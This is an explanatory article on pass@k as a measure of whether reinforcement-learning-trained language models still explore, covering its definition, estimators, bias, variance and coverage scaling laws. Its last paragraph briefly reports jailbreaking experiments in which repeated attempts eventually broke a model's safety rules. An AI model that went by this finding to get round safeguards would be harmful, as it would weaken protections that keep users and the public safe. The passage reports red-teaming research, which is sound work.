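# Measuring whether a trained policy still explores: pass@k and related metrics

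## What does it mean for a trained policy to keep exploring?

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. Researchers who train language models to reason use it to judge whether a model still reaches a broad range of solutions after training or has narrowed to a few. They care because further training can only build on what the model still produces, and because many reasoning systems sample several answers to a problem and need only one to be right, which helps only if the samples differ. But "a broad range of solutions" could mean at least three things, and a model can lose one of them while keeping another.

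### The policy and its training

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded. Its policy is a probability distribution over the actions available in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is its whole reply, so Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines the policy as a distribution over possible completions. The model builds a completion one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. Because each draw is random, two runs on the same prompt will usually produce different completions.

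Temperature controls how often the sampler picks tokens other than the most likely one. The sampler divides the model's token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1 have about 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2. No temperature above zero reduces a probability to zero, but samplers often set the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero as a separate step. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite text the generation rules permit keeps some probability, though often so little that nobody will ever see the text. So "the model cannot produce this" nearly always means that it did not produce it in the attempts people made.

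A verifier is an automatic check that marks an output right or wrong, for example by comparing it with a known answer or running unit tests on a program. In mathematics, the output usually contains a chain of thought, the written reasoning before the final answer, but the verifier typically checks only the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for reinforcement learning that uses the verifier's result as the reward.

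The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of outputs. GRPO scores each output by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two outputs in a group of eight are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

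Unlike RLVR, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example outputs chosen in advance. These examples can come from a person or a stronger model, so they can contain a method that the model would almost never have found by itself.

To say that training narrowed or widened anything, we need to compare the trained model with the base model, which here means the model as it stood before the training under study. Elsewhere the term means a model fresh from pretraining on raw text, but many experiments start from a later stage. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pretrained models as the baseline for its mathematics comparisons, but some of its coding comparisons start from models that had already gone through instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests paired with good replies) or distillation (training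 on another model's outputs). The baseline in those cases already includes the effects of the earlier stages.

### What the policy never draws, training cannot reward

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent must balance exploration, which means trying actions it knows little about in the hope of finding a better strategy, with exploitation, which means repeating actions that already earn reward. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen et al., 2025) applies this trade-off to RLVR. Plain GRPO has no separate exploration mechanism, so all its exploration comes from the spread of the policy's own samples.

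GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning that it learns from outputs of the model being trained, so the spread of those outputs strictly limits what the model can learn. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that training can reinforce a correct line of reasoning only if the model samples it.

Suppose a policy solves a problem with a particular correct strategy once in a thousand attempts. A group of 8 samples has a 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, chance of including that strategy at least once. If training samples one such group each time it returns to the problem, the strategy will appear in about one group in 125 on average. A single group would need 693 samples to have an even chance of including it.

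Nor do the other 99.2% of groups leave the rare strategy alone. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often a group contains both right and wrong outputs, and so moves the policy, while containing no instance of a given rare strategy. For group size N, success rate p (the probability that one sampled attempt passes the verifier) and a correct strategy with probability τ, the answer is

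(1 − τ)ᴺ − (p − τ)ᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.5 and τ = 0.001, this comes to 98% for groups of 8. It is 50% for groups of 2, because half of all pairs get the same reward and give no learning signal. It falls to about 14% for groups of 2,000, because groups that large usually include the rare strategy. The danger is greatest at intermediate group sizes, which are practical to run.

A strategy that training never samples can still gain or lose probability, but only indirectly. The probabilities of all outputs sum to one, and in the analysis by Plyusov and colleagues, when correct outputs in the sampled group gain probability, some of it can come from correct outputs the group missed. They simulated a simple policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small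 part of the correct set. The simulation treats each action as a separate item, whereas in a language model the probabilities of similar texts rise and fall together. Plyusov and colleagues warn against applying its group sizes to real training, so the simulation is useful mainly for showing the direction of the effect.

Sampling a strategy once doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep it, either. GRPO gives equal scores to equally correct outputs, so the total credit for a strategy grows with the number of times it appears, as Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) observe in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*. For example, a group might contain five correct algebraic solutions, one correct geometric solution and two failures. Each correct output scores +0.58, so algebra receives 2.89 in total and geometry receives 0.58. In the simple model that Jin and colleagues analyse, the odds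 then shift further towards algebra, although the verifier rewards both equally.

### Three things "still explores" can mean

Problem coverage is the share of problems in a test set that the policy solves at least once within a stated number of attempts. It depends heavily on that number. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 per attempt will almost always go unsolved in 8 attempts, but has about an 86% chance of being solved at least once in 2,000. Yue and colleagues report that RLVR can reduce a model's problem coverage while raising its single-attempt accuracy.

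Strategy coverage is the number of distinct strategies that a policy produces on a single problem within a stated number of attempts. Measuring it requires a rule for when two outputs use the same strategy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, group solutions by the decisive reasoning move, the step that fixes the form of the argument. One of their problems asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. A solver can match each tower with an arrangement of all nine cubes, the ninth being the one left over, or split the count into three cases by the colour of the leftover cube. Both methods give 1,260, and they count as two strategies. A solution by generating functions counts as casework, since it only writes the same three cases in algebra. *FlowBalance* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which a solution counts as a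 different strategy if it changes the mathematical object or criterion that drives the solution, but not if it only changes the phrasing.

The two coverages come apart in strong models. Yang and colleagues gave 80 competition problems to four frontier models of early 2026, which answered 95% to 100% of them correctly. Asked for several strategies per problem, the same models recovered between 46% and 69% of the 217 strategies that the researchers had identified in human solutions posted online. (They listed these in a single reply, on request, which is not quite what repeated sampling would turn up.)

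The third meaning is uncertainty in the output distribution, usually measured by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of the alternatives. Entropy is zero when one alternative has all the probability and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when two share it equally. Token entropy applies this formula to each next token and averages the results over the text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that RLVR mainly alters the entropy of the minority of tokens that were already uncertain. Ni and colleagues describe words such as "Therefore" and "Since" as forks where the reasoning can branch. Answer entropy applies the same formula to final answers. To estimate it, one samples many responses to the same problem and counts how often each answer occurs, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

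Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from ProRL, a small model with unusually long RLVR training, and from its base model, itself distilled. Average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so the trained model's token choices were less predictable but its final answers varied less. Much of the fall in answer entropy was healthy, since accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% and a policy that always gives the right answer has an answer entropy of zero. But *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that answer entropy fell after RLVR even on questions the base model had almost never answered correctly. On such questions, the policy often converges on a wrong answer.

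### One problem, three policies

Two positive numbers a and b add up to 10. Find the largest possible value of √(ab), with proof.

The answer is 5. Algebraically, (√a − √b)² cannot be negative, and expanding it gives a + b ≥ 2√(ab). Since a + b = 10, √(ab) is at most 5. Geometrically, if a point divides the diameter of a semicircle into lengths a and b, the perpendicular from that point to the arc has length √(ab), which cannot exceed the radius of 5. The maximum is reached when a = b = 5.

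Now take three policies with invented probabilities, and suppose that every failed attempt gives 25, having reported ab and forgotten the root.

| Policy | Algebraic | Geometric | Failed | Solved within 8 attempts | Expected routes in 8 attempts | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 98% | 1.51 | 0.67 |
| Trained policy A | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.10 | over 99.9% | 1.01 | 0.33 |
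| Trained policy B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 1.99 | 0 |

Policy A solves the problem more often than the base model but almost never uses the geometric route. Policy B solves it every time and still uses both routes. Answer entropy fell for both policies. It fell further for Policy B, even though B kept more strategies, because B's answer is 5 whichever route it takes.

Token entropy is no more reliable. Policy A might word its one algebraic argument in a hundred ways, which keeps its token entropy high. Policy B might begin with "Expand" or "Draw" with equal probability and then produce one of two nearly fixed proofs. Averaged over a text of 200 tokens, that single choice gives a token entropy of about 0.003, so policy B appears to have stopped exploring.

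Computing entropy over whole strategies instead of tokens doesn't fix this, as Jin and colleagues show, because the total mixes variety among correct outputs with variety among failures. In their example, one policy has two correct strategies with probabilities 0.49 and 0.01 and two kinds of failure at 0.25 each. A second policy has two correct strategies at 0.25 each and two kinds of failure at 0.49 and 0.01. The policies have the same total entropy and success rate, but in eight attempts the first produces 1.07 distinct correct strategies on average and the second produces 1.80.

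Policy A's loss of strategies does no harm on this problem, but it could do a lot on a similar one where only the geometric route works. If the route's probability also falls from 0.10 to 0.001 there, the chance of a solution within eight attempts drops from 57% to 0.8%, so the policy loses coverage as well as strategies. Whether this happens depends on how far the shift away from the geometric route generalizes, which we can't tell from the first problem alone.

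Researchers have used pass@k for more than one of these meanings. Ni and colleagues treat it as the range of solutions that reinforcement learning can reach, and Deng and colleagues use it alongside policy entropy as a measure of exploration ability. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) note that the field also implicitly treats pass@k at large k as a check that solution diversity has survived training. They measure token entropy, answer entropy and the number of distinct answers separately. Does pass@k measure problem coverage, strategy coverage or uncertainty in the output?

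## How is pass@k defined and estimated?

Pass@k measures problem coverage, because its formula does not depend on how the policy solves a problem. Researchers introduced the metric to measure how often a program generator could produce working code if it had several tries, not to study exploration.

### Origins in code generation

Researchers used to grade generated programs mostly by textual similarity to a reference solution, which penalizes correct programs that are written differently. *SPoC* (Kulal et al., 2019) ran the programs instead. Its system translated pseudocode into C++ line by line, with up to 100 candidate translations per line. It tried combinations of these lines in descending order of probability until a program compiled and passed a set of public tests. That program counted as a success only if it also passed hidden tests. The metric, "success rate at B", was the fraction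 of examples solved within B trials. The best search method reached 44.7% in 100 trials, against about 25% for the most probable translation alone. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used the same metric.

The current form of pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex models. They credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues but changed what counts as an attempt. Instead of successive items in a ranked search, as in SPoC, they used independent random samples from the model, and the mathematics below depends on the samples being drawn this way. The Codex paper also introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each.

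Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the best of k samples. Much of the gain from drawing more samples disappears without the oracle. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra fine-tuning, solved 77.5% of HumanEval when the researchers used the tests to pick from 100 samples, but 44.5% when they picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token.

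Other groups soon adopted the metric. *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022) reported pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 of 29.3%, 49.9% and 75.0% for its largest model, compared with 28.8%, 46.8% and 72.3% for the largest Codex model. For each k, the paper took the best result from three sampling temperatures, so the three figures for one model may come from different temperatures, and so from different policies.

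### The definition, and where to take the average

Suppose a policy solves a problem with success rate p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For that problem, then,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For a test set, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the problems. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems on which the largest Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Treating these three as a tiny test set gives the following values:

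| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with p = 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Problem with p = 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Problem with p = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| pass@k (average of the three) | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |
| Formula applied to the average success rate | 0.358 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the common mistake of averaging the success rates before applying the formula. This treats the problems as if they all had the same, average difficulty. But extra successes on the easy problem don't help solve the hard one, so Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, say to compute the metric for each task before averaging.

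Pooling the success rates overstates pass@k for every k above 1, unless all the problems are equally hard. As p increases, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises steeply and then flattens, so it is concave, and the average of a concave function's values is never more than its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The notation in the Codex paper makes this mistake easy, because its appendix writes the formula as 1 − (1 − pass@1)ᵏ, where "pass@1" means the success rate on a single problem. Putting a benchmark's overall pass@1 into that formula gives the bottom row of the table.

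### Estimating pass@k from a batch of samples

In practice nobody knows p. The simplest approach is to draw k samples for each problem and record a 1 if any of them passes and a 0 otherwise. This is right on average, but Chen and colleagues note that it can have high variance, since all the work on a problem yields a single yes or no. They instead drew a larger batch of n samples per problem (n = 200, for k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed

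1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The formula gives the fraction of k-sized subsets of the batch that contain at least one success. There are C(n, k) subsets of that size, and C(n − c, k) of them are drawn entirely from the n − c failures. With 10 samples, 2 successes and k = 5, 56 of the 252 subsets contain only failures, so the estimate is 196/252, or 0.778.

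In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) use this counting to prove that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated batches equals the true value. The samples in any k positions chosen before looking at the results are k independent attempts, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The estimator averages over every choice of k positions, so its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The subsets overlap, so their results are not independent, but the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even when the items are dependent.

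Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. The count c follows a binomial distribution, so i successes occur with probability C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. With i successes, the share of all-failure subsets is C(n − i, k) / C(n, k). The expected share is the sum of the products of these two terms over i from 0 to n − k. The identity C(n, i) × C(n − i, k) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, i) simplifies each product. Factoring out (1 − p)ᵏ leaves the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, which sum to one, so the expected share is (1 − p)ᵏ.

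If the batch has fewer than k failures (n − c < k), every subset of size k contains a success, so the estimate is 1. This agrees with the convention that C(a, b) is zero when b exceeds a. With n = 10 and k = 5, six successes are enough to give an estimate of 1, which doesn't mean that the policy always solves the problem. When c = 0, the estimate is 0, but the policy may still be able to solve the problem.

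Computing the formula literally is a bad idea. A program that builds C(200, 100) from factorials needs 200!, which has 375 digits and overflows ordinary floating-point numbers. Chen and colleagues therefore simplify the ratio and evaluate it as a product, term by term. One way to write it is

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/n) × (1 − k/(n − 1)) × … × (1 − k/(n − c + 1)),

with one factor for each success. To see why, fix the k positions and place the successes in the batch one at a time. The first misses the chosen positions with probability 1 − k/n. The second has n − 1 places left, of which k are still in the chosen set, so it misses with probability 1 − k/(n − 1), and so on. For the batch above this gives 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, and 1 − 2/9 is 0.778 again. When there are fewer than k failures, one of the factors is 1 − k/k, so the product is zero without any special rule.

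The estimator uses k only after sampling is finished, so one batch of n samples gives the whole curve up to k = n. For example, two successes in ten samples give estimates of 0.2 at k = 1, 0.378 at k = 2, 0.778 at k = 5, 0.978 at k = 8 and 1 from k = 9. These estimates aren't independent because they all come from the same counts, so a lucky batch can raise the entire curve.

The pass@k estimator assumes that the n samples are independent draws from the same policy on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a misuse that sets n to the number of test cases run on a single program and c to the number it passes. The formula still returns a number between 0 and 1, but the result doesn't measure success over repeated attempts.

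### Why the obvious formula is biased

The plug-in formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, underestimates pass@k on average, even for a single problem. It replaces p in the definition with the observed fraction c/n.

For p = 0.2, n = 10 and k = 5, the true pass@k is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. The table lists how often each number of successes occurs and what the two estimators give for it.

| Successes c | Chance of this c | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
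|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 1 | 0.990 to 1 |
| Average over batches | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

The unbiased estimator is correct on average over all batches, but it can be wrong on any one of them. In the row for c = 2, it is too high by about 0.106, while the plug-in estimate is exactly right because the observed fraction equals the true success rate. More than a third of batches contain at most one success, and both estimates for those batches are well below 0.672, so the unbiased estimator has to exceed the true value on other batches to compensate. The c = 2 row is also not a reason to use the plug-in formula whenever a batch has two successes, because an evaluator couldn't tell that the estimate was right. Success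 rates of p = 0.1 and p = 0.3 also produce two successes fairly often.

The plug-in formula underestimates pass@k on average because of the same concavity that made pooling overstate it. Going from two successes to one lowers the plug-in estimate by 0.263, while going from two to three raises it by only 0.160. Random variation in c therefore lowers the estimate more than it raises it. Pooling has the opposite effect because it averages before applying the concave function, rather than applying the function to each noisy count.

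Chen and colleagues also explain the difference in terms of sampling. The plug-in formula gives the probability of finding at least one success when drawing k samples from the batch with replacement, while the unbiased estimator gives the probability when drawing without replacement. Five draws with replacement from a batch of ten include at least one repeat about 70% of the time, and drawing the same failure again adds no new chance of success.

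The reason to avoid the plug-in formula is its bias, which does not shrink when results are averaged over many problems. On 164 problems like the one in this example, the random error falls to about 0.02 for either estimator, but the plug-in estimate is still too low by 0.079. *QuestA* (2025) gives excessive variance as the reason instead, but in this example the plug-in estimate has a standard deviation of 0.27 and the unbiased one 0.29. The plug-in estimate also has a slightly smaller mean squared error on a single problem. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the unbiased estimator can have slightly higher variance when n is small.

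The shortfall also shrinks as n grows. With 50 samples instead of 10, the plug-in average in this example rises from 0.594 to 0.656, although the policy is the same. Chen and colleagues warn that results can therefore seem better with more samples, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. If a laboratory evaluated a base model with 10 samples per problem and the trained model with 50, the plug-in formula could show a gain in coverage that training had not produced.

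### When k is close to n, and beyond it

Unbiased estimates can still be noisy, and they are noisiest relative to the sampling effort when k is close to n. At k = n, the only subset is the whole batch, so the estimate is again either 0 or 1. At k = n − 1 there are n subsets, but any two of them share all but one of their members, so averaging over them reduces the noise little. Averaging cancels more of the error when the subsets share fewer samples. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance from this overlap, by working out how many samples two randomly chosen subsets have in common.

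For a problem with p = 0.01, the true pass@100 is 0.634. An estimate from exactly 100 samples is always 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Doubling the batch to 200 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.30. Splitting those 200 samples into two separate groups of 100 and averaging the results would reduce it only to 0.34, because this uses less of the information in the samples than averaging over every subset of 100. If a batch contains exactly one success, the estimate is k/n, so one rare success raises the estimate from 0 to 1 when n = k, but only to 0.5 when n = 2k.

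For large n, Walder and Karkhanis give the variance on one problem as approximately k²p(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻¹/n. The delta method, which *MaP* (2025) uses, gives the same expression by multiplying the variance of c/n by the squared slope of the pass@k curve. The approximation can underestimate the variance when n is small. In the example with p = 0.2, n = 10 and k = 5, it gives 0.067, while the exact variance is 0.083.

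*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) bounds the effect of this noise on a benchmark score by assuming that every problem has the least favourable success rate. On HumanEval, the 95% margin of error is at most 5.0 percentage points with n = 32 and k = 16, and at most 3.4 points with n = 128 and k = 32. The paper recommends an n of two to four times k. These margins cover only the randomness of sampling answers. A small test set adds uncertainty because the score also depends on which problems it happens to include.

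When k > n, the estimator has no subsets of k samples to average over. Walder and Karkhanis use a theorem of Kolmogorov's to show that no other formula can match pass@k on average for every p in this case. The expected value of any function of n pass-or-fail results is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, but 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ has degree k.

Adding more problems doesn't generally help either. Singh and Singh (2026) prove this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* for problems drawn at random from a population. In a small version of one of their constructions, the first population has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, half the problems have a success rate of about 0.211 and half about 0.789. With three samples per problem, a problem drawn from either population has exactly a one-in-four chance of yielding each possible number of successes, from zero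 to three, so no number of problems would be enough to distinguish them. Yet after 100 attempts per problem, about 1% of the first population would remain unsolved and practically none of the second.

Singh and Singh also measured the ambiguity on real data, using published records of 10,000 attempts per problem for Llama 3 models on mathematics and coding benchmarks. With 16 samples per problem, the highest failure rate at k = 1,000 compatible with the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark, even assuming unlimited problems of the same kind. With 64 samples, the range on the MATH benchmark narrowed to about 3%. The size of the ambiguity depends on the whole distribution of problem difficulty. When researchers fit a curve to small batches and extend it to large k, the extended part relies on an assumption about how many very hard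 problems there are, which usually can't be checked from the samples.

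## What does pass@k show that a single-attempt success rate hides?

Pass@1 is the average success rate across the problems in a test set. It is 0.5 both for a policy that solves every problem half the time and for one that solves half the problems every time and the rest never. Pass@k at larger k distinguishes the two policies, because extra attempts help only on problems whose success rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

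At k = 2 the added information is exactly the variance of the success rates. Two attempts at a problem both fail with probability (1 − p)². The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so if m is the mean success rate,

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − Var(p).

Pass@3 also depends on how lopsided the spread is, and each larger k brings in one more feature of the distribution.

### Two methods that solve different problems

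Suppose one method always solves the first half of a test set and never the second, while another solves only the second half. A policy that picks between them by coin toss on each attempt has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem. A policy that always uses the first method has a success rate of 1 on half the problems and 0 on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With eight attempts, the mixing policy fails a problem only if it picks the wrong method all eight times, so its pass@8 is 1 − 0.5⁸, or about 0.996. The other policy's pass@k stays at 0.5 for any number of attempts.

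This is the strongest argument for reading pass@k as evidence about strategies, but it assumes that different strategies succeed on different problems. If both methods solved the same half of the problems, the mixing policy would also stay at 0.5, and losing one method would leave the curve unchanged. A policy could also reach 0.996 with a single method that works half the time on every problem.

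The policy also has to mix methods within each problem. A policy that tosses the coin once per problem and uses the chosen method for all eight attempts still uses both methods equally often across the test set, but its expected pass@8 is only 0.5.

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, found a milder form of this in practice. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. About 97,000 of the training solutions used depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation to its end before backing up, and about 65,000 used breadth-first search, which advances several lines together. Both searches used rules of thumb to skip unpromising lines, so some puzzles could be solved by only one of them. On many puzzles, the trained models used one search almost exclusively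 across repeated samples. Balancing the training data reduced this skew, but the models still favored one search on many puzzles.

Training a separate model on each kind of search and giving each model half of the attempts left pass@1 about the same or slightly lower, but raised pass@1024 by up to 8%. The gain reached 20% on puzzles selected because one of the two searches nearly always failed on them, so the benefit was largest where the assumption of the two-method example held best. Splitting the training data at random between two models sometimes helped too, but never more than splitting it by method.

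Part of this gain follows from arithmetic alone. If the two methods fail with probabilities q₁ and q₂, splitting k attempts evenly between them leaves the problem unsolved with probability (√(q₁q₂))ᵏ. Choosing a method at random for each attempt, with equal chances, leaves it unsolved with probability ((q₁ + q₂)/2)ᵏ. The first probability is never larger than the second, by the AM-GM inequality, which is also used to solve the √(ab) problem. With success rates of 0.4 and 0, eight attempts solve the problem 87% of the time when split evenly and 83% when mixed at random.

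### When the mean rises and the curve falls

Training can push a policy from the mixed case towards the one-method case while also raising its mean success rate. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on school mathematics. As supervised fine-tuning continued, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. The success rates on individual test problems moved towards 0 and 1. They suggest that the model was settling on one answer per problem, which pushes the success rate towards 1 if the answer is right and towards 0 if it is wrong. The solutions also became less varied in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and meaning, so the fall in pass@4 and pass@32 was accompanied by a loss of variety.

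Dang and colleagues also prove that pass@k is at most

1 − ((1 − m)² + Var(p))^(k/2).

At k = 2, this upper bound equals the exact formula above. At larger k, it can be far above the true pass@k. For the policy that always uses the first method, the bound on pass@8 is 0.94, but the true value is 0.5. More variance also doesn't always mean a lower pass@k. Suppose one policy has a success rate of 0 on a tenth of the problems and 5/9 on the rest, while a second has 0.2 on half and 0.8 on the other half. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The second has more than three times the variance, yet its pass@8 is 0.916, compared with 0.899 for the first. The first policy is limited by its share of problems with a success rate at or near zero, and that share matters more as k grows.

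### The shape of the curve, and why two curves cross

On one problem with a small success rate p, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 0.1/p attempts, 63% after 1/p and 90% after 2.3/p. Plotted against the number of attempts k on a logarithmic axis, this chance forms an S-shaped curve. A benchmark's pass@k curve averages these S-curves across its problems, each centred near its own 1/p, so pass@k is roughly the share of problems with a success rate above 1/k. The curve starts at pass@1 and, as k grows, approaches the share of problems with a nonzero success rate.

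On a linear k axis, the pass@k curve never gets steeper, because attempt k + 1 adds the average of p(1 − p)ᵏ, where p is a problem's single-attempt success rate, and that average never grows with k. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* that their Qwen3 models had concave curves up to k = 32, while their Llama 3.2 models typically had convex ones. They don't explain the difference. A pass@k curve can be convex only on a nonlinear axis, such as a logarithmic one, where the convex part is the lower part of an S-shaped curve. A model would produce a convex curve over this range if many of the test problems had success rates below 1/32.

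Pass@k can hide changes at large k, where scores may already be near 100% and have little room to rise. On *MATH-500*, a common set of 500 competition problems, the base model in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) already had a pass@256 of 96.2%.

Two pass@k curves cross when the policy with the higher average success rate also has more problems with a success rate near zero. For example, suppose a base model has a success rate of 0.3 on half of the problems and 0.02 on the other half, and training changes these rates to 0.9 and 0.001.

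| | k = 1 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.160 | 0.498 | 0.525 | 0.934 | 1.000 |
| Trained model | 0.451 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.548 | 1.000 |

The trained model is far ahead on one attempt but has fallen far behind by a hundred. If training had raised the success rate on every problem, the trained model's curve would be higher at every k. A crossover too large to be sampling noise therefore proves that the success rate fell on at least some problems. It doesn't prove that any became unsolvable, and in this example the two curves meet again by 10,000 attempts.

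Researchers have measured crossovers after RLVR, but not in every comparison. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared a range of RL-trained models with the models they were trained from and found that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1. However, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail to solve it in ten, so crossovers could still occur at larger k.

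Pass@k is averaged over problems, so gains on some can cancel losses on others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* with a small image classifier. They first trained it on data in which some classes were much more common than others, then applied GRPO with a reward for naming the right class. When the GRPO data emphasized the rare classes, pass@k rose at first and later declined, because the classifier was getting worse at the common ones. They argue that the same kind of forgetting can hide language models' gains on hard problems. Histograms of per-problem success rates before and after training would show both the gains and the losses, using only the samples already drawn for pass@k.

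### Why coverage keeps growing with more samples

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured pass@k for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, but every Pythia model stayed at zero. On SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to fix real issues in software repositories, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

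For most models and tasks, "Large Language Monkeys" fits coverage c with the formula log c ≈ akᵇ, where a and b are fitted constants, both negative here. When c is close to 1, −log c is nearly the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls roughly as a power of k. The paper also finds that models from the same family have S-shaped coverage curves with similar slopes, shifted sideways when k is on a logarithmic axis. Dividing every problem's success rate by ten would cause such a shift if the rates were small, because the policy would then need about ten times as many attempts for the same coverage. Rising curves that differ only by a sideways shift never cross, so a crossover after training means the distribution of success rates across problems changed shape as well as overall level.

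The power law comes from averaging over problems, provided that enough of them have tiny success rates. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential decline on each problem in the Pythia data.

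If success rates p are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)ᵏ is 1/(k + 1), so about 9% of problems remain unsolved after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Problems with high success rates are usually solved within the first few attempts, so those left after k attempts mostly have success rates around 1/k or less.

More generally, suppose the density of success rates near zero behaves like Cpᵇ⁻¹, where b is now a positive number. For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ, and integrating Cpᵇ⁻¹e⁻ᵏᵖ over p gives CΓ(b)k⁻ᵇ, where Γ(b) depends only on b. So the unsolved share falls as k⁻ᵇ. When b = 0.5, many more problems have success rates near zero than in the even spread, and ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share only by a factor of about 3.2. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in k requires a density of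 this form near zero.

Their account also explains an exception. In experiments on jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), most models' curves followed a power law in the number of attempts, but the curve for Llama 3 8B Instruct improved faster than any power law. Every prompt eventually worked against that model within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts to slow the average improvement.

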